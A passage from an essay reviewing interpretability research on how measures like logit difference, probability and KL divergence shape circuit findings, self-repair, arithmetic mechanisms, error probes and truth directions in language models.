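When another subject replaces the original, the last token appears over four times as important as the middle ones if measured by probability, but nearly equal to them if measured by logit difference. The order reverses in the noise experiment. The likely reason is that probability tracks logits exponentially, so it exaggerates the largest contributions near a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda give the same explanation for probability plots looking too sharp. The pattern also held in GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. But the corruption method matters about as much as the measure here, and GPT-2 XL answered only 49 per cent of the prompts correctly.

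Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a larger effect when they automated the search. Their algorithm works backwards from the output, one connection at a time. It replaces what the connection carries with activations from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the chosen measure worsens by less than a threshold. They scored how well the algorithm separated the connections in the circuit people had found by hand from all the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the Mary and John task, it scored 0.87 with KL divergence as the measure and 0.59 with the logit difference.

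The logit difference did badly partly because the algorithm tried to make it as large as possible. Some of the circuits it found for this task had a logit difference above 15, while the whole model's is 4.11. Such a circuit favours "Mary" far more strongly than the model does, so it does not explain how strongly the model favours it. KL divergence penalises overshooting as well as undershooting. But a rival method that ranks components by estimated importance did better with the logit difference, scoring 0.84 against 0.79 with KL divergence. The handmade circuit is also an imperfect standard, and Conmy and colleagues suspect that such circuits include unnecessary connections and omit important ones.

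Makelov and colleagues measured both the logit difference and whether the model's answer changed. They patched one direction in the activations of a multi-layer perceptron in layer 8, taking its value from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order. This cut the logit difference by 46.7 per cent on average but changed the answer on only 4.2 per cent of prompts. The two results are consistent. If a lead of 3.5 falls by 46.7 per cent, about 1.9 remains, and "Mary" is still more than six times as probable as "John".

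They defend the logit difference on the ground that several components often contribute to one signal, so three patches of this size would together change the answer even though one does not. That justifies calling a component a partial cause of the lead. It doesn't make any one of them a difference-maker for the answer. Averages need care as well: another direction they patched reversed the lead on average, with a decrease of 111.5 per cent, and yet most answers stayed the same. (Makelov and colleagues think the first patch worked through a pathway that the model does not normally use, so its result shows how the measures come apart and not how the model does the task.)

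### Heads that lower the right name's score

Two attention heads in GPT-2 small, in layers 10 and 11, consistently lower the score of the correct name. Researchers call them negative name movers. The model answers "Mary" despite them, so it would be odd to cite them to explain why "Mary" ranks first. But they are part of the reason its lead is 3.5 rather than larger, and they also affect its probability.

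Arithmetic alone can make a measure miss heads that lower the right name's probability. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the right name from the original sentence started with an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the mean, which for a decrease meant at least 0.027. Of the two such heads, the one in layer 11 lowered the probability by 0.022 and went undetected. They detected both heads with the logit difference, which has no floor. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original name's probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability.

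Whether the logit difference reveals negative heads depends on how researchers use it. Zhang and Nanda looked for any head that changes it, in either direction. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm searched for connections that a circuit needs to keep the logit difference large. Deleting a negative head makes it larger, so the algorithm never found these heads with that measure, at any threshold. With KL divergence, the algorithm found them only at a very low threshold, along with many heads that nobody had identified as part of the circuit.

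Negative heads also make it hard to judge a circuit by its logit difference. Suppose the helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 3, giving the model a logit difference of 3. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and none of the negative heads also has a logit difference of 3, so it scores 100 per cent even though it leaves out most of what produces the model's result. Heimersheim and Nanda described this in 2024 as an unsolved problem.

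### When later components make up the loss

Removing a component often changes the output by less than the component contributed, because later components respond to the removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the favoured answer's logit, and later multi-layer perceptrons that normally lower that logit lowered it by less. At middle layers, these two changes together offset about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit.

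Wang and colleagues had seen the same thing in the Mary and John circuit, where "backup" name movers took over when the main ones were removed. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, caused this. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as a general explanation because their own model was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to individual heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with the change in that logit when they removed the head. If a head directly adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, and it sometimes overshot,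 so that the model did better without the head.

How much self-repair matters depends on the effect. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, "Mary" and "John", and a researcher removes a component that directly adds 2.0 to "Mary"'s lead over "John".

| State of the model | Lead of "Mary" | Probability of "Mary" | Top-ranked word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | 0.95 | Mary |
| Component removed, later components held at their old values | 1.0 | 0.73 | Mary |
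| Component removed, later components free to respond | 2.4 | 0.92 | Mary |

If the effect is the logit difference, the component makes a difference of 2.0 before repair and 0.6 after it. If the effect is the probability, repair shrinks the difference from 22 percentage points to under 4, and a researcher who ignores differences below 5 points would say that removing the component did nothing. If the effect is the top-ranked word, the component makes no difference even without repair. The proportionate cause of that effect is more general than this component's activity, namely that the contributions in favour of "Mary" add up to more than those in favour of "John".

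A component may be a cause of the answer even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged, because other components may compensate for the loss. Removal alone therefore cannot distinguish an idle component from one with a backup. Rushing and Nanda raise this problem when they ask whether a perfectly repaired component is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Philosophers call the problem preemption. If a soloist sings while an understudy waits in the wings, the soloist causes the audience to hear the song, even though they would have heard it without her. McGrath and colleagues raise the same question about responsibility and suggest turning to theories of actual causation, which aim to identify what caused a particular event even when a backup was ready.

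*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) partly remedies this by removing the main heads first. Scoring each head of GPT-2 small by removing it alone from the intact model separated the eight known backup heads from the others little better than chance (0.60, where 0.5 is chance). Scoring each head by how much more it mattered after the three main name movers were removed raised the figure to 0.94. A backup head can therefore have little effect on the choice of name in the intact model but a large effect once the main name movers are gone.

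### Backups and counterweights

The word "repair" suggests that a later component detects the damage and steps in. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that usually nothing steps in. On their view, the later component was already pushing against the removed one, and stops when there is nothing left to push against. The numbers in the illustration fit either story:

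| | Removed component | Other components | Later component | Lead of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact model | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Backup, after removal | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Counterweight, intact model | 2.0 | 2.4 | −1.4 | 3.0 |
| Counterweight, after removal | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

The difference matters for Rushing and Nanda's question. If the later component is a backup, the small drop of 0.6 understates the removed component's work, because the backup took over some of it after the removal. If the later component is a counterweight, 0.6 is a fair figure for what the pair together contributed to the lead, because the counterweight was already cancelling 1.4 of the removed component's 2.0.

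To tell the two apart, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true or false and removed the signal in steps. They moved the neurons that mainly carried the verdict from their value on a true statement towards their value on a matching false one, or the reverse. A backup that switches on when the signal is gone should stay flat and then rise, while a counterweight should change linearly with the signal. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the results at settings in between fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

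On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights, including some that earlier researchers had described as backups. This suggests that negative heads and self-repair are largely the same phenomenon, seen before and after a component is removed.

The theory probably doesn't cover everything, since three of the ten heads did not follow the rule and the main experiments concern a single true-or-false task at one position in the text. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M, a small open model. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, suppression of the answer almost disappeared, as with a counterweight, but backup heads also contributed more. When they cut only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups, the extra contribution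 did not appear, although it should have if the two were simply and directly coupled.

Researchers also disagree about how much self-repair comes from the rescaling step that models apply before computing logits. Removing a component tends to shrink the total that this step rescales, so the step amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to it, while Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5 per cent in the cases they checked. Both could be right, since the first figure comes from attention heads on ordinary text and the second mostly from neurons on one narrow task.

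### Should a good circuit pass under every measure?

Heimersheim and Nanda say that the choice of measure matters when researchers are exploring, but that once they have a candidate circuit and want to confirm it, "all metrics should agree". If so, the measures are different ways of finding the same cause, and these discrepancies are a temporary inconvenience.

The reply is correct for a perfect circuit, one that gives every token the same probability as the model does. The KL divergence is then zero, and the logit difference, the probability and the ranking all match because they can be calculated from those probabilities. Real circuits are approximate, and a close match on one measure does not guarantee a close match on another. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90 and "John" 0.01, while the circuit gives them 0.90 and 0.001 and spreads the remainder over other words in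 the model's proportions. The KL divergence is only 0.014, but the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 6.8 in the circuit, compared with 4.5 in the model.

Conmy and colleagues scored five circuits for a task in which a small model fills in variable names in the documentation of a Python function. For comparison, the full model has 1,377 connections and a logit difference of 0.48.

| Circuit | Connections | KL divergence | Logit difference |
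|---|---|---|---|
| Search using KL, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Search using logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Eight handpicked heads, all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Handmade circuit, specific connections | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Search using KL, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

Both measures put the five circuits in the same order, which supports the reply. But three of the five have a negative logit difference, so on average they favour a wrong variable name, and one of those three is the circuit that served as the standard of correctness. A ranking also doesn't determine what score a circuit needs to pass. The handmade Mary and John circuit has a logit difference of 3.24, or 79 per cent of the model's 4.11, which looks like a respectable pass, but its KL divergence of 0.44 allows the probability of a word to differ from the model's by as much as 0.47 on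 average.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap somewhat. *IBCircuit* (2026) finds circuits for the Mary and John task that outperform those from two older methods, including Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, on both logit difference and KL divergence as the number of connections falls. Doing well on both measures makes a circuit a better candidate than doing well on only one.

Even a circuit that scores well on several measures can leave out causes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) scored circuits for three tasks, including Mary and John, by KL divergence and accuracy. Some connections lead to a point where either of two inputs would be enough, as with a head and its backup. Adding these connections made little difference to either score for two of the three search methods tested. This is expected because the output barely depends on a backup while the main head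 is working. A circuit can therefore score well on every measure and still give wrong predictions about what happens when someone removes the main head.

More than one circuit can also pass the same test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, and found that circuits with different connections did the same computation and were largely interchangeable. They also found that a circuit's accuracy depends on how researchers run it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the search had rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points on the same measure, compared with keeping only the selected connections.

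## A correct sum and its digits

Researchers treated the word "Mary" as a single unit however they measured it, but a description of a numerical answer can pick out one digit and ignore the rest. When a model completes "36 + 59 =" with "95", we can describe its answer as ending in 5, being in the nineties, being 95 or being correct.

| The effect | What settles it | Another sum with the same effect |
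|---|---|---|
| Ends in 5 | The last digits add up to 5 or 15 | 28 + 17 |
| Is in the nineties | The total is between 90 and 99 | 50 + 41 |
| Is 95 | The total is 95 | 40 + 55 |
| Is correct | The answer matches the total | Any sum the model gets right |

"Ends in 5" and "is in the nineties" are both coarsenings of the exact number, and neither is a coarsening of the other, so the cause of one can be present with or without the cause of the other. But the table lists only conditions on the question. Finding out whether a model has an internal variable for each condition requires experiments.

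### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a stand-in for the model's multi-layer perceptrons, built out of features, and used it to draw a graph of which features feed which others on this prompt. The graph has two main pathways that run side by side. In one, features for numbers of roughly the right size feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds another for "the sum is near 92". In the other, features for the last digits feed one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which feeds "the sum ends in 5". The pathways meet near the end of the model and together favour 95. (When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.)

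The feature for 6 plus 9 is like scarlet in the case of Sophie the pigeon. It is enough to make the answer end in 5, but a feature for 7 plus 8 would have had the same effect. The later feature, "the sum ends in 5", is the better candidate for the proportionate cause because it leaves out which digits produced the 5.

Explaining why the answer is 95 takes both pathways. If the rough estimate is accurate to within 4 either way and so covers 88 to 96, only 95 in that range ends in 5. Explaining why the answer is in the nineties also takes both, because the range includes 88 and 89. But here it matters only whether the last digit is 8 or 9, which would put the answer in the eighties, or between 0 and 6, which puts it in the nineties. This is the carry in another form. The tens digits of 36 and 59 add up to 8, and adding the 6 and the 9 takes the answer into the nineties.

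The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of features in the real model. Reversing the feature for the final 6 made the model answer 98. The last digit changed, but someone who measured only whether the answer was in the nineties would have reported no effect. Reversing the features for rough size disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit pathway. The exact numbers are harder to predict. Reversing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, and the graph doesn't show why.

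The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in texts with no written sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the volume number and the journal's founding date imply a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model changed the year from 1995 to 1998. The same cause of a number ending in 5 therefore recurs across texts that few people would class as one task.

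### Separate neurons for separate digits

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested whether different neurons handle different digits when four open models add and subtract three-digit numbers. They gave every neuron in the relevant layers a Fisher score for each digit position. A neuron scores high if its activation is similar on problems that share a step in that position, such as 7 + 1 in the units column, and different on problems that do not. They then grouped the neurons that scored above a threshold for each position, which gave a units group, a tens group and a hundreds group. The groups were largely distinct, but together they included about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B.

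They then patched one group at a time. Llama 3 8B completes 347 + 231 with 578. When they replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512, which equals 773, the model answered 573. The table gives the share of 200 additions in which patching replaced only the intended digit.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
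| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These results are good evidence that different neurons help cause different digits. In Llama 3 8B, patching the hundreds group raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.23 to 45.79 per cent. But the separation is far from complete. When Baeumel and colleagues patched the units group in the same model, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points and that of the intended answer rose by 31. Other mixtures of the two sums' digits gained 18 points, and the remaining 30 or so went to answers that fit no mixture, so the patch evidently did some general damage as well. The figures also come from whichever threshold worked best for each group.

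None of these problems involved carrying, so Baeumel and colleagues also patched the units group on 347 + 231 with its activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If the group also handled the carry, the answer should have become 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The units group seems to supply the last digit without carrying the 1. If 36 + 59 works the same way, the units group can explain why the answer ends in 5, but something else has to turn the 8 in the tens column into a 9.

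The fourth model, Gemma 2 9B, writes numbers one digit at a time. Just before it writes the first digit of a three-digit answer, it has a large hundreds group, a tens group that shrinks after a few layers, and no units group. Its next token is "5", while Llama's is "578". Explaining the next token therefore means explaining one digit in Gemma but the whole sum in Llama, because the two models split up text differently.

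### Digit groups or a bag of heuristics?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already described a less orderly mechanism in the same Llama models, as well as in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They argue that the models do arithmetic with many neurons that each apply a simple rule of thumb, rather than with a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. On 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the logit of 158, which together makes it the highest.

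Nikankin and colleagues used patching to find that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to recover most of the right answer's score. They matched 91 per cent of those neurons to a recognisable rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points on the problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. One would expect this if each answer depends on several rules at once.

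Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the rules of thumb are pieces of the digit groups. Among the highest-scoring neurons, they found one for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. The check was small and informal, and some rules fit the suggestion poorly, such as "between 150 and 180", which depends on both the hundreds and the tens digits.

Most of the disagreement seems to arise because the two papers explain different effects. Nikankin and colleagues measured the probability of the whole answer and asked which single neurons contributed to it, while Baeumel and colleagues measured which digit changed and asked which groups of neurons could change one digit without the others. An answer can depend on hundreds of small rules that are also grouped by digit. The two accounts do differ on how organised the process is. The patching results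 count against an unordered bag of rules, since exchanging an arbitrary handful should not replace one digit and leave the other two unchanged. The missing carry counts equally against the idea that the units group carries out the school method.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a third account. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a kind of helix before adding them, and they propose that the models add by manipulating the helix. A helix can hold a number's size as a position along its length and its last digit as an angle around it, so this account fits two pathways at least as well as it fits a bag of rules.

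All of this work explains how models reach their answers, which differs slightly from explaining why the answers are correct. Nikankin and colleagues located their circuit using only problems that the model got right, so the circuit cannot show what separates those from the ones it got wrong. When they compared 50 of each in Llama 3 8B, the problems it got wrong had more applicable rules on average, but the rules supported the right answer slightly less strongly.

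### The same token can be right or wrong

The token "95" is correct after "36 + 59 =" and wrong after "36 + 58 =". For the first question alone, "is correct" and "is 95" pick out the same output and so have the same proportionate cause. When the effect covers many questions, the two descriptions pick out different outputs and can have different proportionate causes.

Suppose a researcher can fix the total that a model computes for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. If she fixes it at 95, the model will always answer 95 and be right on 96 of the sums, just under 1 per cent. If she fixes it at 94, it will be right on 95 of them. No total gives more than 1 per cent. The rule for finding proportionate causes, with a small tolerance, therefore puts all these states in the same group. The total makes almost no difference to whether the answer is correct, even though it almost completely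 determines whether the answer is 95.

Correctness depends on how the computed total relates to the question. Similarly, a key's shape explains why it opens a particular door, but the keys that open their own doors have no shape in common. The same is true of intermediate results within a single prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku works out (4 + 5) × 3, its features for 4 + 5 push towards answering 9, as they would if the question ended there. Other features respond to the form of the expression and lead the model to use the 9 as a step towards 27.

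For questions of fact, correctness also depends on the world. If a model names a country's prime minister, its answer can become wrong after an election even though nothing inside the model has changed. An internal cause can therefore determine whether an answer is correct only if the questions and the facts are held fixed.

Within those limits there might still be a general cause, such as every step of the computation having worked. That condition is real, but it combines many separate ones, and the answer is wrong if any of them fails. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. In most errors, the model either lined the numbers up wrongly, as if one had extra zeros on the end, or made a mistake about carrying in a column that added up to 9 or 10. These two kinds accounted for 87.9 per cent of errors by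 Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 per cent by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 per cent by GPT-5.

The two kinds of error probably have different sources. GPT-5 reads digits in blocks of three and was noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which suggests that the blocks cause the misalignment. Carrying errors looked independent of one another. If each risky column has a 0.05 probability of going wrong, a sum with ten of them comes out right about 60 per cent of the time. So "incorrect" covers at least two sorts of failure, and explaining a wrong answer by "a misalignment or a missed carry" is like explaining a peck by "a red target or a tickle".

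### What a probe for errors can show

Even if correctness is a relation, a model could contain information about whether that relation holds. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested for this in Gemma 2 2B, a small model that gets many three-digit additions wrong. They trained probes on its activations at the equals sign, just before it answers, to predict three things.

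| What the probe predicts | Accuracy in late layers |
|---|---|
| The first digit the model is about to write | About 92% |
| The first digit of the true sum | Over 90% |
| Whether the two match | Over 90%, where guessing gives 50% |

Sun and colleagues balanced the data so that the model was wrong half the time. A probe therefore could not find the true digit just by reading off the model's answer. They used a coarse definition of "correct" that considers only the first digit, so 583 would count as correct for a sum that makes 573. They chose the first digit because most of this model's errors occur there.

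A probe that finds the true sum might be doing the addition itself. To check, Sun and colleagues showed that probes could read the digits of the two numbers from layer 5 with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, although probes for the true sum succeeded only much later. If the probes could add, they should have succeeded as soon as the numbers were available. So they probably don't do the whole sum, but they could still be finishing one that the model has partly worked out. Sun and colleagues similarly conclude that the probes refine partial and noisy information that the model fails to use fully.

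The probe for matches is useful whichever is true. When Sun and colleagues trained it on bare sums and applied it to the steps of word problems, it still detected errors with over 80 per cent accuracy. They also had the model redo the steps the probe flagged, which corrected up to 11 per cent of the wrong ones and spoiled none of the right ones. But this success doesn't show that anything the probe reads causes the answer. The match may be a by-product of the activations containing both the true digit and a stronger wrong digit. The wrong digit's strength would then explain the error.

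### Does one direction cover every kind of correctness?

Several groups have looked for a direction that separates correct items from incorrect ones on any subject. They usually find it on one set of questions and test it on another. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

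Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on models' own answers to seven sets of questions. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not between those and biology or mathematics. Training on six sets did not produce a probe that worked well on the seventh. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took a simpler route, subtracting a model's average activations on wrong answers from its average on right ones. They used the resulting direction to choose among the options in multiple-choice tests, and compared its accuracy with that of choosing the option to which the model gave the highest probability. A direction from school science questions had these effects in three small models:

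| Test | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Biology exam questions | +5.0 to +20.4 |
| Questions that invite popular misconceptions | +4.8 to +12.9 |
| Choosing the most natural end to a passage | −26.7 to −11.0 |

A direction found on the misconception questions themselves gained at least 38 points. The model seems to represent "the right option" differently depending on the test.

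Arithmetic and fact do sometimes share a direction. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on true and false equations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe separated true from false statements about cities with an AUROC of 0.96. Despite the apparent contradiction, this effect differs from the one Azizian and colleagues found, because Poulis and colleagues had the model read finished statements, while Azizian and colleagues had it produce answers. Recognising a true sum and recognising a true fact may have more in common than working out a sum and recalling a fact.

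Transfer was fragile even for statements. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred poorly to the statements about cities, unless the prompt included a question about whether the statement was correct. With that question, it scored 0.96. A probe trained on whether exactly two of two listed cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model had the information in a form that the first probe could not detect.

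Failed transfer is weaker evidence of separate causes than it looks, because some of it may come from poor training examples. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that, on a broad set of exam questions, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that their science direction did better on biology questions than a direction from those questions' own small practice set.

 

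Armstrong and colleagues saw the same thing. Their science direction did better on biology questions than a direction taken from the small practice set for those questions.

The angle between two directions also predicts transfer poorly. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' models, the science and biology directions were nearly at right angles, yet the science direction added 20 points on biology. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that this can happen because activations vary along only a small fraction of the available dimensions, while an ordinary angle gives every dimension equal weight. When they weighted each dimension by how much the activations vary along it, the similarity between two probes predicted transfer almost perfectly (an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary measure).

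Ying and colleagues also found a direction that works across many kinds of truth by training one probe on all of them together. The kinds included definitions, logic, fiction and ethics, as well as cases where a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion. After removing the general directions, they could still find others that worked for only one kind. They think both general and specific directions exist.

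However, a probe that works across tasks does not necessarily reveal a cause common to them. Suppose one direction tracks correctness on sums and is constant on questions of fact, while another does the reverse. Adding the two gives a direction that works for both, even though no single variable inside the model tracks correctness on both. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be such a mixture.

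They tested its influence by steering Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measuring the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering with the specific directions multiplied this ratio by about 1.05 on average. Steering with the general direction multiplied it by about 0.93, making the model slightly worse. Both effects are small, and the specific directions mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured. The test covered only factual questions, so some other direction could still matter more widely. None of these experiments found a single intervention that raised accuracy on sums, factual recall and common-sense questions alike, which would be evidence for a common cause of answering correctly.

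## From one prompt to a task and a whole reply

"Answering correctly" covers so many kinds of question that it may have no single cause inside a model. Choosing the right name in sentences about Mary and John is a much narrower effect, but it still covers thousands of prompts, and researchers usually look for one circuit that explains them all. The effect being explained can also range from one token to the model's whole reply.

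### One label, one circuit

Most automated searches for a circuit begin with a set of prompts that share a task name. For each prompt, the search scores every connection in the model by how much it affects the output. It then averages each connection's scores over all the prompts and keeps enough of the highest-scoring connections to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

The averaging assumes that the model handles every prompt in the same way. Suppose connection A scores 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, while connection B scores 0 on the first half and 1 on the rest. Both average 0.5, so the search returns a circuit containing both, although the model never needs both on the same prompt. If B scored 1 on only 2 per cent of the prompts, its average would be 0.02 and the search would probably drop it.

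Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the assumption is false. One of their tasks was addition. In another, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and has to complete "Box D contains the". They searched for a circuit on each task and then on an even mixture of the two, keeping 5 per cent of the model's connections each time. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 1 means the circuit recovers the model's full logit difference, and 0 means it does no better than no circuit.

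| Prompts used in the search | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are useless on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. If someone had given the mixture a single name, its scores would not have shown that it combined two tasks. The mixed circuit is largely the other two side by side. Of its connections, 15 per cent are shared with only the addition circuit, 55 per cent with only the box circuit, 28 per cent with both and 2 per cent with neither.

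### Does one task have one circuit?

Addition and boxes are clearly different tasks, so Rai and colleagues also looked within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, such as using three people in a sentence instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on another variant of the same task. They counted a circuit as transferring if it did about as well there as the other variant's own circuit. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models.

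| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence that one task name can cover two mechanisms. The 86 one-way transfers are harder to interpret. A circuit that adds three numbers may include everything needed to add two, so the model could be using one mechanism more or less fully, or two that partly overlap. The totals also depend heavily on the box task, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. So some tasks do split into different mechanisms, but the results don't show that most do.

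Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before searching for circuits. Their program records which connections matter on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar records, and then finds a circuit for each cluster. On a mixture of name sentences and repeated sequences, it produced seven clusters in GPT-2 small, and none of them contained both tasks. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, although the researchers had set the number of clusters for these pairs. In four of the seven pairs, the new circuits clearly divided the variants between them, while splitting the prompts at random gave some division of this kind in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split, and Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

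Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoided averaging by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method starts from the attention heads that directly affect the answer. It identifies the signals from earlier components that made each head attend where it did, then repeats this for the heads that sent those signals. On the Mary and John task, the circuits fell into families. GPT-2 small had two, one for each order of the names, while Pythia-160M had more families, all small, that followed the wording of the sentence.

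The same head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the right name in both families of prompts, but it relies on different signals in each. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer, Mary, is the second name. Several earlier heads mark it with a signal that an automated description calls "second item in a parallel pair". If Mary comes first, that label doesn't fit, and the head relies on more general signals about repeated structure. A language model wrote and checked these descriptions, so they are only suggestive.

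If the traces are right, whether the task has one cause depends on how far back in the model one looks. The head's attention to the right name can explain the answer in both orders, but the earlier "second item" signal can explain it in only one. A researcher who wants one cause for the whole task should therefore cite the head's attention, while one who asks how the model found the name needs two explanations, one for each order.

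### Different connections, same cause

Circuits can also differ because the search had several equally good connections to choose from. Makou and colleagues found that many of their 75 circuits were interchangeable. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. The model read a series of unrelated words, then the first five again, and had to copy the word that had followed them. The researchers took the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a control set that mixed all four. They ran the search three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

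In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, which made the circuits look specialised, but the difference was small. In the largest model, circuits from the same band shared 39 per cent of their combined connections on average, against 37 per cent for circuits from different bands. Most of the variation between circuits therefore appeared even when the researchers repeated the search on the same kind of words.

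To find out whether the remaining difference mattered, they used a transfer test. They started with the connections the search had found in all five conditions, then added those it had found for only one band. If the connections added for rare words are specific to rare words, they should improve accuracy on those words and do little for common ones. In Pythia-410M, the additions raised accuracy by 45 percentage points on their own band and by 43 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the original band. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by at most 3 points.

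The circuits also shared most of the connections they needed. In the four models above 70 million parameters, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. The smallest model's figures are unreliable because it often failed at the task. The result was similar for subject–verb agreement, where between 94 and 99 per cent of the gain carried over.

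Makou and colleagues also patched activations between bands at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt that supplied the activations at least 94 per cent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. This method resembles the rule for proportionate causes, which groups internal states by what happens when someone sets them. But the patch worked best in late layers, where the activations may already contain the answer. The result is therefore better evidence that the model stores the answer in the same way for rare and common words than that it finds the answer in the same way.

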